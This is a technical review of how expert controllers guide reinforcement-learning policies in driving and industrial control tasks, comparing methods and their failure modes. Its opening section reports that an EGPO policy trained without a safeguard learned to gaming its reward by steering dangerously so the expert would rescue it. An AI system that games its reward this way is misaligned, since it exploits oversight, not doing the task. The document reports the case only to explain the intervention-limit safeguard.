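In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) studied both kinds of error in the MetaDrive simulator. Their method, EGPO, trains a driving policy online under a guardian made up of an expert policy and a switch. If the expert assigns the learner's proposed action a probability below a threshold, the switch lets the expert drive instead.

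This arrangement can reward the learner for driving badly, because the reward depends on how the car moves, whoever is driving. When the learner proposes a dangerous action, the expert takes over and drives well, and the learner receives the reward. When Peng and colleagues trained a policy without any safeguard against this, it learned to steer straight for the edge of the road. In tests without the expert, it never reached its destination and had an average return of 38. The full method, which includes the safeguard, succeeded in 85% of test runs, with a return of 388.

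The safeguard is a limit on the number of interventions per episode. EGPO enforces it with an adjustable penalty, as O3SRL does for its cost limit. The penalty per intervention grows while the policy exceeds the limit, so a policy that earns slightly less reward by itself can score higher than one that relies on the expert to intervene. SAILR's penalty for each override serves the same purpose.

A learner reduces interventions by proposing actions the expert would accept, so limiting interventions also trains it to imitate the expert. With the driving reward set to zero, leaving interventions as the only signal, the policy still succeeded in 79% of test runs. If the expert were faulty, the learner would pick up the expert's faults in the same way.

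Peng and colleagues kept the expert but replaced the switch with a rule that intervened when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The success rate fell from 85% to 57%, and the average number of collisions and similar events per test run rose from 0.56 to 0.91. They suggest that hand-written rules cannot cover every dangerous situation.

They tested two less-trained versions of the expert, which succeeded in 60% and 30% of test runs. With these experts, training became more dangerous and the final policies earned less reward. The test does not isolate the effect of the expert's errors, though, because the switch uses the expert's own probabilities, so a bad expert also makes the switch worse. Their safety proof also depends on the quality of the expert. It bounds the expected failures during training by a multiple of the expert's chance of failure per step, so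 doubling that chance doubles the bound.

### Five ways of using one controller

Many industrial plants already have a competent but imperfect controller. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared five ways of using such a controller to train a policy. All five start from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, and can ask the controller for an action in any state:

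- IBRL executes either the controller's action or the policy's, whichever the critic values more highly. Its training target makes the same comparison at the next state.
- JSRL-curriculum starts each episode with the controller and then hands over to the policy. The handover comes earlier as training proceeds.
- JSRL-training-time lets the controller act for the first part of training and then withdraws it for good.
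- Residual SAC adds a learned correction of limited size to the controller's action.
- EDGE, the new method in the study, chooses between the two actions at random, with odds that depend on several critics.

EDGE scores an action by the critics' lowest estimate minus κ times the gap between their highest and lowest estimates. The controller then acts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[score of controller's action − score of policy's action]/τ))

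where τ sets how sharply the odds respond. In the coolant example, the five estimates run from 4.8 to 5.2 for the fully open valve and from −1 to 14 for the half-open one. With κ = 1, the scores are 4.4 and −16. If the controller proposes the fully open valve and τ is 10, the controller acts about 88% of the time.

The four simulated tasks were to control an aircraft that has to fly in a circle, four connected water tanks (FourTank), a glass furnace and a running robot. The experts were ordinary feedback controllers for the first three tasks and a fixed pattern of rhythmic movements for the robot. Each method had the same number of tuning trials and trained for a million steps, with 100 training runs per task, or 50 for the robot.

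| Method | Aircraft | Running robot | Glass furnace | FourTank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 4,766 | 291 | 4,315 | 246 |
| SAC, no expert | −6,099 | 666.9 | 5,406 | 243.1 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 5,413 | 239.4 |
| JSRL-curriculum | 9,291 | 817.5 | 5,405 | 239.0 |
| JSRL-training-time | 9,651 | 773.5 | 5,409 | 237.2 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 738.8 | 5,424 | 250.4 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 5,416 | 242.7 |

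All of these agents learn online, with new experience throughout training. The scores are returns, and nobody counted crashes. The learners' scores also average only the middle half of the training runs, so 25 of 100 policies could crash every time without changing the result. This matters on the aircraft task, where some runs crashed early.

The benefit of an expert is clearest on the aircraft task, where SAC alone failed badly and four of the five guided methods scored about twice as much as the controller. The expert made little difference on the other two industrial tasks. On the furnace, no guided method beat SAC by more than about 1%. Berthelot and colleagues state the same for FourTank, but their table shows a statistically significant gain of 3% for Residual SAC on that task.

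The paper also concludes that engineers should deploy the controller on FourTank and the furnace, because no guided method clearly beat it. This is reasonable for FourTank, but in the furnace every learned policy, including the one trained without an expert, scored about 25% more than the controller.

### Three ways in which guidance failed

Berthelot and colleagues call the first failure a critic blind spot. When IBRL's critic assigns a higher value to the controller's action than to the policy's in some state, IBRL executes the controller's action and records the result. It collects no new data on the policy's action in that state, but training still adjusts the policy using the critic's value for that action. If the controller is nearly as good as anything the learner can find, this problem may persist in many states.

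On FourTank, IBRL scored lower than SAC without an expert (239.4 against 243.1, p = 0.031 in a one-sided test). The same test found no such effect in the furnace. The blind spot is also unlikely to fully explain the FourTank result, because both versions of JSRL scored even lower there and neither chooses actions by comparing critic values.

Better evidence comes from variants of EDGE trained on the aircraft task for 300,000 steps. A variant that always took the action with the higher minimum estimate scored 2,293. The score rose to 6,109 with random choice, 5,468 with a penalty for disagreement among the critics, and 6,230 with both. Either change alone therefore gave most of the improvement. But IBRL reached 9,536 after a million steps, slightly more than EDGE, so the blind spot may mainly slow learning down.

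The second failure is residual saturation. If the controller sets a feed valve to 0.2 and the correction cannot exceed 0.3, the policy can never go above 0.5, even if the best setting is 0.7. The limit helps when the controller is good. On FourTank, Residual SAC matched the controller from the first evaluation, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps.

On the aircraft task, Residual SAC scored 3,211, far below the other guided methods. Saturation explains why it did not reach 9,000, but not why it scored less than the controller's 4,766, which it would have matched with a correction of zero. Some of that gap may be noise, since the controller's score comes from at most 20 runs that varied widely.

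The third failure, buffer poisoning, affects JSRL-training-time, which fills its buffer with the controller's experience before the policy takes over. If the controller is bad, the policy starts from bad data and can no longer get help.

### Degrading the controller

To test for poisoning, Berthelot and colleagues disturbed the controller's settings during training. With a strong disturbance on the aircraft task, JSRL-training-time scored −6,590 and EDGE scored −4,745, a statistically clear difference. But EDGE had scored 6,230 without the disturbance after the same 300,000 steps, so the badly tuned controller ruined the performance of both methods, and the result hardly shows that EDGE is robust. The evidence from the running robot is clearer, because only JSRL-training-time lost most of its score on that task.

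Another test used a random policy as the expert in place of the controller. EDGE then scored 185 on FourTank, while nearly all its other variants scored 240 to 245. The lower score suggests that the gate did not fully learn to ignore a useless expert.

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another online method, which withdrew its expert more successfully. The task was to swing up a pole on a cart, and the expert planned its moves with an internal model whose masses were wrong by up to 90%. The method phased out the accurate expert after 9.8 million steps and the least accurate one after 2.2 million. The learner reached about 70% of the maximum score at every level of error except the worst, where it still finished with a higher score than the same algorithm without an expert.

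Berthelot and colleagues also tested the methods at deployment with a constant offset in the controller's action and with random noise in the sensor readings. The noise affected the learner's readings, so it is not strictly a fault in the expert. On the aircraft task, Residual SAC was the only method whose return stayed positive under these disturbances, although it was the weakest guided method without them.

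Return can understate this kind of damage. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a running robot with a recovery policy that intervenes during online training, and it counts falls as well as reward. The test added noise to every action, whether it came from the main policy or the recovery policy:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
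| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

At the highest noise level, the reward was 60% lower and there were ten times as many falls. The number of falls varied greatly between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### A rule for choosing a method

Berthelot and colleagues turn their results into a decision rule based on the controller's quality, whether a failure ends the episode, and which disturbances the engineers expect.

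| Situation | Recommended | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Controller at about 90% or more, failure does not end the episode | Residual SAC | IBRL |
| Controller at about 60% or less, failure does not end the episode | IBRL, JSRL-curriculum | Residual SAC |
| Failure ends the episode | JSRL-curriculum, EDGE | Residual SAC |
| Controller badly tuned during training | JSRL-curriculum, EDGE | JSRL-training-time |
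| Action or sensor disturbances at deployment | Residual SAC | none |

The rule, presented as guidance for others to test, is a useful set of hypotheses, but it comes from the same four tasks that it explains. The furnace, whose controller rates 80%, falls between the first two rows. On the aircraft task, the two recommended methods scored slightly lower than IBRL and JSRL-training-time, which the rule does not cover.

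The quality measure also needs correcting. It is defined as the controller's return divided by the return of SAC without an expert. On the aircraft task, that gives 4,766 divided by −6,099, which is meaningless. The percentages in the paper instead match the controller's return divided by the best score of any method, and engineers could not know that score before choosing one.

### What should carry over to a fixed log

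Saturation should carry over completely, because it depends on the size of the permitted correction and not on the data. The corresponding advantage should carry over too, since a policy that starts as a zero correction to a good controller performs well before training. If the same controller also produced the logged data, a small correction keeps the policy close to that data.

The blind spot is likely to be worse offline. Online, IBRL lacks new data on the policy's action only while the critic prefers the controller's. If the critic overestimates the policy's action, IBRL takes that action and the result corrects the critic. Offline, there is no such correction, so the policy's action can keep being chosen over the expert's. EDGE's random choice would not help, because its purpose is to collect data on the policy's actions. In a finished policy at 92 °C, it would mean half-opening the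 valve 12% of the time with nothing learned. Penalising disagreement among the critics needs no new data and should still help, provided the critics disagree in unfamiliar states.

Whether poisoning carries over to offline learning depends on when the faulty expert acts. If it produced the log, an offline learner is worse off than JSRL-training-time, which later gathers its own experience, and a behaviour constraint would pull the policy towards the expert's mistakes. If careful operators produced the log and the faulty expert acts only at run time, the training data remain sound.

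An offline learner cannot discover by trial that dangerous proposals bring rescue, but it could learn the same false lesson from a badly kept log. Suppose an automatic safety system replaces an operator's half-open valve setting with a fully open one, but the log records the half-open setting with the safe outcome. The critic will then attribute that outcome to the half-open setting. Berthelot and colleagues deliberately made this mistake in one variant of EDGE, storing the policy's proposed action instead of the executed one, and its score on FourTank fell to 210. Plant logs intended for training should therefore record the executed action.

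The rankings after a million steps, the learning speeds and the gradual withdrawal of a bad expert all depend on fresh data. The results for disturbances at deployment may also be too optimistic. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) found that policies trained offline were more vulnerable to disturbed actions than policies trained online, and attributed this to the offline policies' limited experience.

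### Faulty guidance after offline training

Offline tests with faulty experts are scarce. The closest to a test of a faulty safety expert is ExID's test of rule quality, in which very bad rules left the policy worse than CQL alone. Two later studies degrade the source of guidance but continue with online learning. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) uses demonstrators taken from an early stage of training, and *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) starts from a policy trained on deliberately corrupted data.

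*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a faulty safety expert. The researchers trained policies offline by imitation, froze them, and combined each with a second network that steers it towards a new goal, such as more speed or less effort. The second network is not a safety expert, but they deliberately damaged it and measured the effect with no further learning.

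Their method weights each recommendation by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. With equal shares for both sources, the action is

(p_policy · a_policy + p_adviser · a_adviser) / (p_policy + p_adviser)

Suppose the policy sets a feed valve to 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its precision is 100. A faulty adviser recommends 0.9. If the adviser's standard deviation is 0.5, its precision is 4 and the combined setting is 0.32. If its standard deviation is 0.05, its precision is 400 and the combined setting is 0.78. The method therefore protects against a faulty adviser only if the adviser is also uncertain.

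The results fit this pattern. The frozen policies had an average return of 1,410.5 alone and 1,499.8 when combined with a random adviser, so the worthless advice did no harm. An undertrained adviser lowered the return to 1,110.0, and one with random noise in its network's parameters lowered it to 639.6. Hossain and colleagues describe their method as degrading gracefully. That description does not fit a 55% loss, although the method did better than simply averaging the two sources, which scored 362.0 with the noisy adviser. The loss was probably this large because the noisy adviser remained confident, as a controller with the wrong settings would.

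An undamaged adviser could do just as much harm to a policy that was already good. Combining the adviser's actions with those of policies trained on the best data lowered the return in at least eight of nine cases at every weighting. A two-legged walker that scored 4,920 alone scored 78 when the formula gave its own policy 90% of the weight, and its episodes ended early. A gate that is usually 10% open could do similar damage in states where the policy needs no help, but one that closes completely leaves the policy's action unchanged.
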